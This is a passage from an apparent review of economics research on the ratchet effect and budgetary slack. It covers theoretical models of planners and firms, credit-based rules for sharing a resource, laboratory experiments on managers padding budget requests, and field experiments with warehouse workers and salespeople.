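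The planner's payment stays at 10 here to keep the arithmetic simple. In the full model, the planner changes both the payment and the fee, and able factories may all hide, all reveal themselves, or split between the two. When they split, just enough of them hide that the planner's remaining doubt makes hiding and revealing equally profitable.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by paying more per unit in the first year. The able factory above would reveal itself if the first-year payment exceeded about 13.4. Freixas and colleagues show that if a higher payment always makes hiding costlier, the best first-year payment is at least as high as the best payment in a one-year plan. The planner may also choose terms that the less able factory can't accept, so that an able factory could hide only by producing nothing. The planner may prefer this even if it would want both factories to operate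 in a one-year plan, so the less able factory may close only because the able one could imitate it.

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) replace the two kinds of firm with a continuous range of ability. The regulator sees only each firm's costs. The paper proves that no first-year payment scheme can make every firm reveal its ability.

The proof compares firms of nearly equal ability. A firm that passes for a slightly less able one loses very little in the first year, because a small move away from its best choice barely affects its profit. If the gap in ability is 0.01, the loss is of the order of 0.0001. The second-year gain is of the order of 0.01, because the regulator now overestimates the firm's costs by about that much. The regulator could remove the incentive to imitate less able firms by paying extra for low costs. But then a slightly less able firm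 could imitate a better one for a year, collect the extra pay and quit before the harder terms arrived. Any payment large enough to prevent the first kind of imitation is too large to prevent the second.

Laffont and Tirole find that when the range of abilities is small, a regulator who cannot commit to both years' terms must either give almost all firms the same cost target or use a very complicated scheme that still groups firms of very different ability. They work out the best single target for a case in which all abilities are equally likely and each unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. In the first year the least able firms work hardest and the most able work least, but average effort is the same as it would be if the regulator could commit. Normal average effort across a set of firms therefore does not prove that the ratchet effect is absent, and a researcher would need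 to look at the most able firms.

Laffont and Tirole also assume that a firm's opportunities elsewhere don't depend on its record. They contrast their model with one by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which employers compete for a manager and judge ability from past results, so the manager tries to look able. A manager who has outside offers and an employer who raises targets after good results would have reasons both to perform well and to hold back.

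### Why promises not to ratchet are hard to keep

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who can commit to both years' terms at the start does best by offering the same scheme in both years, which removes the ratchet effect. In the example, a planner who promises a fee of 50 in each year gets 20 units from the able factory both times. The promise costs the planner nothing, because an able factory that had hidden its ability would have paid only 50 in the second year anyway.

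But once the factory has shown that it can make 20 units, the planner can take another 50 by breaking the promise. The factory can foresee this, so it will hide how much it can make from the start unless it trusts the planner.

Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner is never worse off for being able to commit, since it could always commit to what it would have done otherwise. The best commitment may be a rule for revising targets rather than a fixed target. They cite Holmström's finding that Soviet-style schemes in which the planner announces the revision procedure in advance generally do better than fixed targets, despite the ratchet effect. Such a rule still lets the planner adjust to real changes in capacity.

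They suggest several reasons why planners nevertheless make few such commitments. Planners are free to change the schemes they design, and a successor may not feel obliged to honour them. Writing plans years ahead for many enterprises is also expensive, especially if the planner expects to learn about capacity from other sources and must specify in advance how each piece of news will change the terms. Laffont and Tirole likewise argue that a government can't bind the next administration, and they extend the point to private firms. A company can't fully describe a job before the technology exists, so it gives someone discretion, and that person can use whatever workers have revealed. They mention workers at the clothing maker Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

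Even an enforceable contract may not be enough, because both sides may later agree to change it, and a court will rarely stop them. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* gives an example with a firm and its insurer. The original contract discourages the firm from misreporting its position by making it employ fewer people than would be efficient in some circumstances. The firm's first-period employment then reveals its true position, and both parties would gain by dropping the restriction for the second period. But if the firm expects this change, the restriction no longer discourages misreporting.

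### Sharing a resource by past use

Under ratcheting, heavier past use leads to a larger budget. Organisations that share a computer cluster or a telescope often do the opposite, giving lower priority to members who have already used a lot. Members then have no reason to waste the resource to protect their later share, but they may gain by asking for less now than they need, so that they have a stronger claim later.

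In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study members who each contribute a fixed amount, called an endowment, to a pool. Their needs change from round to round. A unit is worth 1 to a member who needs it and 0 otherwise, and members care about their total value over all rounds.

An allocation rule that ignores past rounds can treat members very unequally. Suppose three members each contribute 1 unit a round. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds, while the third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. If the organisation uses such a rule and shares each round's pool as evenly as it can, the first two members receive 4 units each over the three rounds. The third receives only 1, although the others received its full contribution in both of the first two rounds.

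Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, keeps an account for each member. Everyone starts with zero credits, and a member's entitlement in any round is its endowment plus its credits, or zero if it owes more than its endowment. The rule then works as follows:

- If the pool can meet all requests, everyone gets what they ask for.
- If it can't, the rule meets requests up to each member's entitlement. Anything left goes to members with unmet requests, starting with those who have received least so far relative to their endowments.
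- If the pool can't even cover requests up to the entitlements, the rule divides it in proportion to endowments and gives nobody more than their request or entitlement.
- Each member then gains a credit for every unit by which its allocation fell short of its endowment, and loses one for every unit above it.

When the pool exceeds total requests, the rule assigns the surplus to members with low requests, so they earn no credits for units that nobody else used. In the example, the third member has 2 credits by the last round and each of the others owes 1. The third member is therefore entitled to 3 units and the others to none, so it receives the whole pool. Each member finishes with 3 units in total.

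The rule meets a standard that Zahedi and Freeman call credit fairness. Lenders must earn at least one credit for each unit that others could use only because of the loan, and total credits must never grow. Members who are not in debt must receive their endowment, or as much of it as they request. No member may receive more than their entitlement while another with an unmet request receives less than theirs.

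Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous, credit-fair rule can be both efficient and strategy-proof. A rule is efficient if no useful unit goes to waste, and anonymous if swapping two members' requests and histories also swaps their allocations. It is strategy-proof if no pattern of false requests can give a member a higher total than honesty, whatever the other members request and however many rounds have passed.

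The proof needs only one example in which lying pays. Three members again contribute 1 unit each, and their true needs over five rounds are:

| Member | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, any rule with the other three properties must give A 1 unit in the first round, 1 in the second and 2 in the fifth, for a total of 4. Suppose A instead claims to need nothing in the first round. B then takes all 3 units and falls 2 credits into debt, while A earns a credit for the unit it lent. In the second round A and C have identical claims, so each gets 1.5 units. In the fifth round B has lost its guaranteed unit because it is still in debt, so A receives all 3. A's total rises to 4.5, because it gives up 1 unit in the first round but gains half a unit in the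 second and a full unit in the fifth.

In the proof, efficiency ensures that B receives the unit that A declines, and credit fairness turns that unit into a claim for A and a debt for B. Anonymity forces the equal split in the second round, and Zahedi and Freeman leave open whether the result holds without it. A rule can satisfy any two of efficiency, credit fairness and strategy-proofness. For example, the memoryless rule is efficient and strategy-proof. A rule that gives everyone their own endowment every round is credit fair and strategy-proof but leaves units idle.

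LendRecoup is not fully strategy-proof, but it satisfies a weaker condition called online strategy-proofness. A member who has been honest so far can't get more of what it needs in the current round by lying in that round. If the pool is large enough, an honest member already gets everything it needs. In a shortage, a higher request can only bring units that the member doesn't need, and a lower one can't increase its allocation. This removes the incentive to lie only for members who ignore later rounds. A, for example, loses a unit in the first round by lying and benefits only in later rounds.

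Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 members over 500 rounds, using records of computing requests from a Google cluster. No member did worse under LendRecoup than it would have by keeping its own endowment, but about 36% did under two earlier rules that also take past allocations into account. The simulated members always requested what they needed, so the results don't show how much harm lying would do.

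*Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) bounds how much users can gain by lying under one of those earlier rules, dynamic max-min fairness, which favours whoever has received least so far. With a single resource and equal users, asking for too much never helps a user. Asking for too little can raise a user's total by about 41% in some cases, but never by more than 50%. With several resources, such as memory and processors, the limit depends on how differently users rely on them and can be higher. Fikioris and colleagues doubt that users would often try this, because they would need to know everyone's future demands and could lose by guessing wrong. That is plausible on a large cluster shared by many strangers, but two departments with well-known busy seasons could predict each other's demands fairly well.

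An honest rule, under which claimants gain nothing by lying, is easier to find when each claimant makes only one request. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, consider a planner who visits claimants in turn with a shrinking stock, as when American states requested medical supplies during the pandemic. Claimants dislike both shortages and leftovers. One honest rule gives each claimant what they ask for, up to a cap. Exaggerating would only leave claimants who need less than the cap with leftovers, and those who need more get the cap anyway. In a two-claimant version, Salamat and colleagues prove that such a cap is the best honest rule if leftovers do the claimants little harm. In their simulations, planners could lose much more by assuming that claimants were honest than by restricting themselves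 to honest rules.

Claimants who return repeatedly can also manipulate prices. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, study a planner who allocates a scarce resource, such as processor time, under a long-term limit. Standard methods attach an internal price to the limit and adjust it immediately after each use, so claimants can move later prices by inflating or withholding their requests. In the paper's simulated games of 1,000 rounds, claimants learned by trial and error to misreport.

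Dai and colleagues' solution is to freeze the internal price for long stretches, charge claimants for what they receive, and occasionally allocate at random in a way that penalizes false reports. A lie can then affect the price only after a delay, and claimants who discount the future care less about the result, just as managers do when planners review targets less often. Slower updating also makes the planner learn the right price more slowly, which lowers the total value of the allocations. They recover most of that loss by predicting demand, since nearly honest claimants are predictable. In the long run, the loss grows almost as slowly as is possible with fully honest claimants.

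## Laboratory experiments on padding

In all of these models, people ask for whatever serves them best. Researchers can rarely test this assumption with budget records, because only the manager knows what the unit needed. In a laboratory, the experimenter also knows this and can measure how much of a request is padding.

### The standard task

Researchers use two versions of the task. In one, participants do simple repetitive work, find out how much they can produce, and propose a target for the next round. Their pay depends on the target and on what they produce in that round. Slack is the gap between expected output and the target, as a share of expected output. In the other, the experimenter draws a project's cost at random and shows it only to the participant, who asks for funds and keeps whatever the project doesn't use. Here slack is the amount the participant takes, as a share of the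 most they could have taken.

Stevens ran the first version with 52 accounting students. They turned two-digit numbers into letters on a computer for three minutes at a time, and six correct answers made one unit. Each student set a budget before each of five rounds. The pay scheme was slack-inducing: it paid $1.35 a round plus 5 cents for each unit above the budget, so the most profitable budget was always zero. By the last round the students were making about 15 units, so one who budgeted 15 earned $1.35 and one who budgeted zero earned $2.10 for the same work.

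Three experiments from the 1980s used tasks of this kind to test what the economic models predict. Young (1985), in *Participative Budgeting*, found that participants' dislike of risk was an important influence on slack, as one would expect if people want a cushion against a bad round. Telling the superior what a participant could produce had no significant effect on slack, but it made participants feel more social pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure padded less.

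Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared slack-inducing pay with a truth-inducing formula of the kind Weitzman analysed. The truth-inducing formula lowered slack, but only when the superior didn't know what the participant could produce. Young's result suggests that when the superior does know, embarrassment may already limit slack, leaving less for the formula to remove.

Waller (1988), in *Slack in Participative Budgeting*, switched participants from slack-inducing to truth-inducing pay. Slack fell significantly only among risk-neutral participants. This fits the theory, in which cautious people report less than the formula implies.

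These results broadly support the models, but participants created less slack than the models predict. Under slack-inducing pay, Waller's participants set their budgets at an average of 80% of what they expected to produce, even though a budget of zero would have paid most. Chow and colleagues found similar results.

### Why people pad less than they could

Perhaps the participants didn't understand the pay scheme or felt watched. Waller's experimenters counted each person's output, and participants in the 1988 study by Chow and colleagues knew the experimenters would eventually see their slack. These early experiments also lasted only one to three rounds.

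Stevens tried to remove both explanations. The students worked in private cubicles, on computers with no network connection, and used identification numbers instead of names. They also went through 15 worked examples of the pay scheme. One group reported each new budget and the previous round's output to the experimenter, who played the manager. Another reported only the budget, and a third reported nothing.

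In the final round, average slack was 36% in the first group, 26% in the second and 60% in the third. Only the difference between the second and third groups was statistically significant. Anonymity seems to have encouraged padding, though the anonymous students still averaged well below 100%. In every group and round, some students took as much slack as they could and others took as little as possible.

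Afterwards Stevens asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they cared what the manager thought of their budgets and how far they agreed that a budget far below the forecast would be unethical. Concern for the manager's opinion averaged 4.5 in the group that reported most and 2.8 in the anonymous group, which reported nothing. Agreement that such a budget would be unethical hardly varied, averaging 4.9 in both reporting groups and 4.6 in the anonymous one. Stevens concludes that concern for reputation limits slack only when someone can see it, while ethical concern limits it in private too. Each extra point of ethical concern went with about 7 percentage points less slack, and each extra point of concern for reputation with about 5.

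The same correlation would appear if students who had just padded their budgets played down the ethics to excuse themselves, as they might have done. A personality test they took the day before avoids this problem. In the anonymous group, students who scored higher on responsibility padded less, though the estimate is fragile because it rests on 18 students and six explanatory variables. The instructions for everyone also included a statement that the company would like budgets to match forecasts, so obedience, rather than conscience, may explain part of this restraint.

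Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found similar restraint in the second version of the task, where headquarters funded any cost within the possible range and never learned the true figure. Participants often asked for less than the maximum, and they did not lie more when lying paid more. The second result fits poorly with a model in which people lie whenever the gain exceeds a fixed amount, because larger gains should then lead to more lying.

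Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, propose that managers weigh the gain from misreporting against their desire to appear honest. A system that gives the owner some information about costs changes this tradeoff. Suppose a project costs 50 and the manager may ask for up to 100. If the system shows only that the cost is below 60, a manager who asks for 59 looks honest and keeps 9. If it shows the exact cost, a manager can look honest only by keeping nothing, and some may prefer to ask for 100 and be seen to lie.

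The experiment produced this pattern, as Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018) recount in *Information system precision and honesty in managerial reporting*. Honesty rose when the owner went from no information to coarse information, but fell when the information became precise. Their study re-examined the drop, which is the more surprising result. In a later working paper, *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit* (Abdel-Rahim and Stevens, 2021), they cite both studies as evidence that people report more honestly when the owner can better judge their honesty. Another recent experiment, *The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty* (2021), is consistent with this. When participants had private information, slack was highest without pressure to account for their budgets and lowest with it.

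### Statements of fact and the power to refuse

People who take less than they can may dislike lying, taking too much, or both. *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) separated these motives by varying how managers worded their requests. If a project brings in 200, a manager who wants 150 can state that it costs 150 or propose that the owner receive 50. Both requests divide the money identically, but only the first can be false. Managers who had the final say padded less if they had to state a cost, but the wording made no difference when the owner could refuse the request. In that case, managers' answers to a questionnaire suggested that they saw the exchange as a negotiation.

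Owners in real organisations can usually reject a budget proposal, so this result casts doubt on how much honesty matters outside the laboratory. Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, tested it again using the original instructions with some changes. The manager's fixed salary came out of the owner's money rather than the experimenter's. They also hid the owner's pay from some managers, reasoning that people who can see both incomes think about a fair split, and that a manager who reports the true cost gets none of the project's profit.

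Managers and owners met a new partner in each of 20 rounds. The project brought in 200 and cost anything from 0 to 200. In a second experiment, the owner also chose the manager's salary. Each group had 15 managers. The table shows the average share of the available slack that managers claimed.

| | Manager proposes a split | Manager states a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the owner's pay | 56% | 49% |
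| Owner's pay hidden | 61% | 41% |
| Owner's pay hidden, owner sets salary | 66% | 51% |

When managers couldn't see the owner's pay, having to state a cost reduced slack by 20 percentage points. When they could, as in the 2008 experiment, the difference was only 7 points and not significant at the 5% level. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other much. Managers seem reluctant to state a false cost even when the owner can refuse, but less so when they can compare incomes and use that as another standard of fairness.

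Antle and Eppen's model has the same structure as this experiment, so it provides a benchmark for the owners' profits. With these numbers, an owner who commits to the best possible cap would fund projects that cost up to 100 and would earn about 50 a round. Owners in the hidden-pay group earned 49 when managers had to state a cost and 30 when managers proposed a split. When managers had to state a cost, their imperfect honesty and the owner's power to refuse therefore earned the owner about as much as the best cap. Fewer projects were also wasted, since owners turned down 29% of requests, whereas the cap would have excluded half of all projects.

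In the models, owners never refuse a request that leaves them a profit. In the experiments, owners sometimes did, and in the second experiment they refused more often when the manager had stated a cost, even after controlling for the profit the request left them. Some owners were apparently willing to give up profit to punish a suspected lie. Paying higher salaries was a worse investment for owners than refusing requests. Managers with higher salaries padded less, but an extra 10 in salary reduced slack by only about 4.

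Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, found much less evidence of honesty. In their experiment, 96 MBA students took turns as producers and managers for at least 40 rounds. The producer set a budget under slack-inducing pay and then secretly chose high or low effort. High effort cost the producer more but raised expected output from 6 units to 8.

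When the manager had to accept the budget, slack averaged 82% during a student's first turn as producer and 91% during the second. When the manager could refuse, it was about 40% in both turns. If both sides cared only about money, the producer would choose low effort and the smallest budget the manager would accept, which was 4 units, or 33% slack. The students padded slightly more than that, so the lower figure is not a sign of conscience.

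Managers may have had a good reason to allow slack. Those who allowed more expected more effort in return, and on average they got it. A manager's expected pay was 59 cents a round, compared with 50 cents if both sides had acted purely out of self-interest. Someone looking only at the budgets would have missed this gain and counted all of the slack as a loss.

The students also treated effort differently from budgets. Even when the manager could not refuse a budget, producers chose high effort about a third of the time, although low effort paid them more and the manager couldn't observe the choice. Schatzberg and Stevens suggest that padding became normal because everyone, while playing the manager, saw how much other people padded. Nobody saw other people's effort, so no norm of low effort could form.

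### Slack that colleagues share

The slack in a real department seldom goes to the manager alone. Church and colleagues put 174 undergraduates into pairs, each with a manager and an assistant who had no say in the request. The true cost was between 4,000 and 6,000 units of an experimental currency, and the manager could ask for any amount from the true cost up to 6,000. In some pairs the manager kept the slack, and in others the two split it equally. Church and colleagues adjusted the exchange rate so that a unit of padding was worth the same to the manager either way.

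Church and colleagues scored honesty from 0, for asking the maximum, to 1, for asking the true cost. Managers who kept the slack scored 0.19 on average, and those who shared it scored 0.10. The gap is modest, and it is significant at the usual 5% level only because the researchers had predicted its direction. Still, it suggests that group bonuses could encourage padding, because they give colleagues a stake in an easy budget. Telling the assistant the true cost and the manager's request made no difference, perhaps because the manager and assistant remained anonymous to each other.

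To test whether concern for the assistant's income explained the extra padding, Church and colleagues let another 23 managers choose whether to keep half or 80% of the slack. The managers kept 80% in 106 of 136 cases and padded as much as before. People who mainly wanted to help the assistant would have chosen the equal split, so these managers seem to have used the assistant's share mainly as an excuse to pad.

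If managers used the assistant's gain as an excuse to pad, learning that the assistant wanted an honest budget should remove that excuse. In a second experiment, 45 assistants first said how far they thought the manager should inflate the budget. Seventeen said not at all, although they would have earned money from padding. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest budget scored 0.62, those whose assistant favoured padding scored 0.23, and those who heard nothing scored 0.25. The last two scores are close, so managers who heard nothing probably assumed that their assistant wanted the money. In the first experiment, 43 of the 44 managers who shared the slack had said they assumed this.

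The message from an honest assistant had a much larger effect than sharing the slack did. It may have worked by removing an excuse, as Church and colleagues argue, but it also reminded the manager of honesty just before the decision. They didn't send the same message to managers who kept all the slack, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

### Pay schemes and moral judgement

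Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011) reported the second half of Stevens's experiment in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*. Another 52 students did the same work under a truth-inducing scheme. They earned 10 cents for each unit in the budget and 5 cents for each unit above it, and lost 15 cents for each unit below it. At these rates, a student's best budget is the output they have an even chance of beating.

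Average slack in the final round was 4% under truth-inducing pay and 41% under slack-inducing pay. The students under slack-inducing pay also disapproved of padding more. They rated their agreement that a budget far below the forecast is unethical at 4.8 out of 7, while the truth-inducing group gave it 3.8, close to neutral. If people adjusted their morals to excuse their conduct, one would expect the opposite. The truth-inducing group had not misunderstood what the company wanted, since its members agreed slightly more strongly than the other group that the company wanted honest budgets.

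Hobson and colleagues conclude that slack-inducing pay makes the budget a moral question because it puts a person's income in conflict with honesty. A simpler possible explanation is that a student who sets the budget too low under the truth-inducing scheme loses 5 cents a unit and takes nothing from the company, so there is less to disapprove of. In either case, people's answers about whether padding is wrong will depend on how their employer pays them. Students with more traditional values or more empathy were also more likely to condemn slack.

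The same argument may explain why honesty seems strong in some of these experiments and weak in others. Hobson and colleagues point out that the 2008 experiments by Rankin and colleagues and by Schatzberg and Stevens didn't tell participants that anyone expected a truthful budget. The experiments also paired anonymous strangers by computer and showed both people how the money would be divided, which invites them to treat the budget as a bargaining game. A company that calls budgeting a negotiation may encourage the same behavior.

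### Students, small stakes and short sessions

When nobody could refuse the request, average slack in these experiments ranged from 20% of the maximum in Waller's to 91% among Schatzberg and Stevens's experienced producers, so the evidence provides no single rate of padding to apply to companies. Results can differ even between similar experiments. In the first experiment by Church and colleagues, managers who shared slack with an uninformed assistant took about 91% of what they could. In the second, which used students from another university and one round instead of six, managers in nearly the same position took 75%. That difference is larger than the effect of sharing. Comparisons between groups within an experiment are more reliable because participants are assigned to groups at random.

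The stakes in these experiments were small, but within the range tested, the size of the possible gain doesn't seem to determine how much people pad. Padding could earn Stevens's students at most about 75 cents a round. It could earn the managers in the first experiment by Church and colleagues roughly $10, and they padded more. But Schatzberg and Stevens's producers could gain less than 35 cents a round and padded most of all, and Evans and colleagues found no more lying when it paid more. A manager whose bonus or staff depends on the budget has far more at stake, and these experiments don't show how such a manager would behave.

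Short experiments probably overstate how honest people would be with more practice. Slack had not settled by the fifth and last round of Stevens's experiment, and in the anonymous group it rose as more students discovered or accepted the budget of zero. The MBA students also padded more in their second turn. Managers who prepare a budget every year have had time to learn how much padding their colleagues get away with.

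On the other hand, a student leaves the experiment after an hour or two and never meets the manager again. Stevens argues that experiments understate the force of reputation and ethics, since a manager in a real organisation who loses a good reputation may also lose pay and prospects. Experience and reputation have opposite effects, and which is stronger probably varies between organisations. It must depend partly on whether superiors can recognise padding.

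Lying is also unusually clear-cut in the laboratory, because participants in the cost version know the exact cost and any request above it is false. A department head has only an estimate, and others, or even the head, may see a high one as prudent. Church and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee about an appraiser who values a house that the appraiser's fiancé secretly hopes to buy. People were more willing to bias the valuation when the house was better than a comparable one in some respects and worse in others than when the two were identical. If managers treat uncertain costs the same way, they will pad more freely than students who know the exact cost.

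## Experiments on the ratchet effect

Unlike the padding experiments, ratchet experiments let one round's output affect the terms of the next. Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991), in *The effects of pay schemes and ratchets on budgetary slack and performance*, combined different pay schemes with ratcheted budgets over several periods.

A ratchet can undo a pay scheme designed to induce truthful reports. Suppose the scheme uses Weitzman's rates of 1, 2 and 4, and the planners base next year's tentative target on the target the manager reports this year, with λ at 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%. A manager who reports one unit less than the factory will produce loses 1 in bonus this year. But next year's tentative target is then half a unit lower, and the manager earns 2 for each unit by which the chosen target exceeds the tentative one. The gains over the following years have a present value of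 about 1.67, so the manager benefits from hiding the unit.

### Planners and producers in the laboratory

Chaudhuri (1997), in *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs*, tested a two-period game much like the one Freixas and colleagues had analysed. An agent's production cost is equally likely to be high or low, and only the agent knows which. A principal sets an output quota each period. As in the earlier model, an agent with low costs should hide them in the first period.

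Agents very often revealed their private information, but principals frequently failed to use it. This leniency meant that agents lost less by revealing the information than the theory implies. However, Chaudhuri describes the agents' play as naive, so they probably had not revealed it in the expectation that principals would be lenient.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran a similar game in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners at work. The theory predicts "pooling", in which every able firm hides its ability. Participants moved towards pooling only gradually and never fully reached it.

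Raising the payments fivefold led more participants to play strategically from the start. Instructions that explicitly mentioned planners and managers had the same effect, but mainly on participants who were managers by profession. Their experience seems to have helped most when they could recognise the situation.

Higher stakes had no such effect on lying in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that people have to work out the advantage of hiding their capacity, and a larger payment makes that effort worthwhile, whereas a manager can see the advantage of overstating a known cost without working anything out.

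In the experiments by Charness and colleagues, competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect whether it favoured firms or workers. If firms compete for workers, an employer who toughens the terms for an able worker may lose that worker to a rival. A worker who holds back when jobs are scarce may lose the job to someone who doesn't. Competition for workers is hard to reproduce inside an organisation, because a department that loses part of its budget can't take its work to another head office.

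### A ratchet in a real warehouse

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, persuaded a company to test a ratchet on its staff. The workers collect products for online orders and scan each item. The company had recently added a bonus to their hourly wage that depended on their speed relative to a target and averaged about 10% of weekly pay. With fixed targets, the bonus raised output by about 12.5%, so the workers did respond to money.

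The researchers then randomly divided 1,294 new workers, who arrived in 40 weekly groups, between two ways of setting targets. Everyone had the same fixed targets in weeks 4 to 6. But 631 knew that their targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be the average of their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the warehouse's usual speed, while the other 663 knew that their own speed would not affect their targets for weeks 7 to 9.

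Suppose the usual speed is 100 items an hour and a worker can manage 110. If the worker goes at full speed in the first three weeks, the later target is 105. If the worker slows to 100, the target stays at 100, but the worker loses credit for 0.1 standard hours per hour worked. In the next three weeks, working at 110 items an hour earns credit for 1.10 standard hours per hour with the lower target and 1.05 with the higher one. A worker who slows down therefore has three weeks of easier work and later recovers about half of the lost credit.

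Abeler and colleagues estimated from workers' response to the introduction of the bonus that those who fully understood the ratchet would slow down by at least 5.5%. The workers who faced the ratchet slowed by 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% slower to 1.0% faster, which excludes the predicted slowdown. Even those who stayed at least until the end of week 9, and so had the most to gain, slowed by only 0.5%.

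A second trial followed 1,447 workers for ten months, which gave them more time to learn. Each month, the average speed of a randomly chosen group determined the next month's targets for everyone. Members of that group worked 1.0% more slowly than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gap reached 1.3% by the end, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

This trial is weaker evidence that workers failed to notice the incentive to slow down. One worker among many hardly changes an average, so even someone who understood the scheme would have gained little by slowing down alone.

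### Did the workers notice?

Workers might have understood the ratchet but had good reasons to ignore it, such as expecting to leave soon, caring little about later pay or fearing they would be fired for slowness. The 5.5% estimate already allows for the chance of leaving and for motives other than pay. The company had a policy against firing people for being slow. A worker could fall 30% below the average speed without attracting attention, and slower workers were not significantly more likely to be dismissed. In the second trial, differences in patience did not explain who responded.

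An online experiment removed these motives. The researchers recruited 430 workers from the same warehouse, promised not to show the company their answers, and paid them to click a button in 90-second periods. The clicks were of no use to anyone. The whole experiment took one session, so patience hardly mattered either.

The first period's target was 300 clicks. In the complex version, the second period's target was the average of the worker's first-period clicks and a number drawn at random from 285, 300 and 315. In the simple version, the target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted first-period earnings from second-period earnings. A third group had fixed targets and no ratchet. The workers then repeated the two periods.

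In the periods when workers could gain by holding back, those in the complex version averaged 440 clicks, which was not significantly different from the group with no ratchet. The model of a fully rational worker predicted at most 397. In the simple version, workers averaged 337 clicks, close to the predicted 347.

The gap between 440 and 337 overstates the effect of complexity, because the simple version also gave workers a stronger reason to slow down. It took back everything they earned in the first period, while the complex version took back only part. Comparing each result with the model's prediction for that version is fairer, but this assumes the model correctly estimates how much people dislike clicking.

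The workers' explanations don't depend on the model. When workers were asked how someone could earn the most over the last two periods, 44% of those in the simple version gave a reason to click less in the first of the two. Only 19% did so in the complex version, where typical advice was to click fast or do one's best in both periods. Almost all of these workers had been through the second warehouse trial, so most of them had not learned to see the incentive despite up to ten months of experience.

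### What hid the incentive, and from whom

The simple scheme differed from the complex one in three ways. To test these differences separately, Abeler and colleagues started with the simple scheme and added one complication at a time, using participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table shows how much of the predicted slowdown occurred and how many participants mentioned a reason to hold back.

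| Scheme | Share of predicted slowdown | Mentioned a reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier earnings come off later earnings | 98% | 80% |
| The same, with a small random change to the later target | 85% | 71% |
| Earlier speed raises the later target instead | 26% | 58% |
| The same, explained in standard minutes instead of money | 13% | 40% |

The biggest drop came when earlier speed changed the later target instead of directly reducing later earnings. Participants then had to work out how clicking fast now would change the value of every later click. The random change also had an effect, even though it barely affected anyone's pay.

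Participants could also notice the incentive and respond too weakly. In the model with the full set of complications, the Mechanical Turk participants did best by not clicking at all in the first period. Anyone who noticed the incentive but only clicked less would have held back far too little.

An incentive can have little effect even when people partly take it into account. The researchers calculated that someone who counted 85% of the later loss would still click about as much as these participants did. The journal version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision* (2025), likewise reports that small degrees of opacity can cause large shifts in behaviour. Training might therefore change workers' behaviour very little if it left them even slightly wrong about a scheme.

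The Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer, best predicted who responded. In the complex version, the warehouse workers who got two or three right slowed down, and the rest did not. About 64% of people in representative samples get at most one right. A test of reasoning backwards from a final move seems more relevant to the problem but did not reliably predict the response. The time people had worked in the warehouse did not predict whether they recognised the incentive. Cognitive Reflection Test scores also predicted responses on Mechanical Turk, which makes it less likely that the test stood out by luck among the several measures.

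The researchers could match 154 of the online participants to their records from the second warehouse trial. Those who had held back online, or explained why one should, also slowed down more at work when their speed counted towards the targets. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of these behaviours slowed by 6.6% more. This response is large given that each worker had little influence on the average. Perhaps they expected colleagues to slow down too, or overestimated their own influence.

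The company benefited from the confusion. If every worker had understood the scheme, the company would have had to raise bonuses by at least 30% to get the same effort. It would not let the researchers try a transparent version in the warehouse because it feared that output would fall sharply. But some of its managers seemed not to have considered the ratchet effect when the discussions began.

### Salespeople and their supervisors

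In *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete (2018) studied 53 salespeople at a large Chilean drinks company. On average, 55% of their monthly pay depended on sales relative to goals in four product categories. For two months, the company raised or lowered the goals for wine and spirits by 15%.

If the wine goal falls from 100 cases to 85, each case sold counts for more, so a salesperson who thinks only of this month should sell more wine relative to spirits. But large sales relative to a low goal can lead to a higher goal later. A salesperson who expects this may do better to sell less wine and stay close to the new goal.

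Brahm and Poblete found that salespeople whose supervisors had rarely raised goals after good results sold relatively more of the product with the lower goal, while those whose supervisors had ratcheted strongly sold relatively less of it. The two responses offset each other, so the average mix of sales didn't change.

The experiment changed the goals but did not control whether supervisors ratcheted. Brahm and Poblete instead measured each supervisor's habits from 25 months of earlier records. They argue that how salespeople were matched to supervisors was largely unrelated to anything that would bias the result. But there were only nine supervisors, and those who ratcheted strongly may have differed in other ways, such as insisting that staff keep to their goals. The evidence that goals affected sales is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear of ratcheting reversed the effect.

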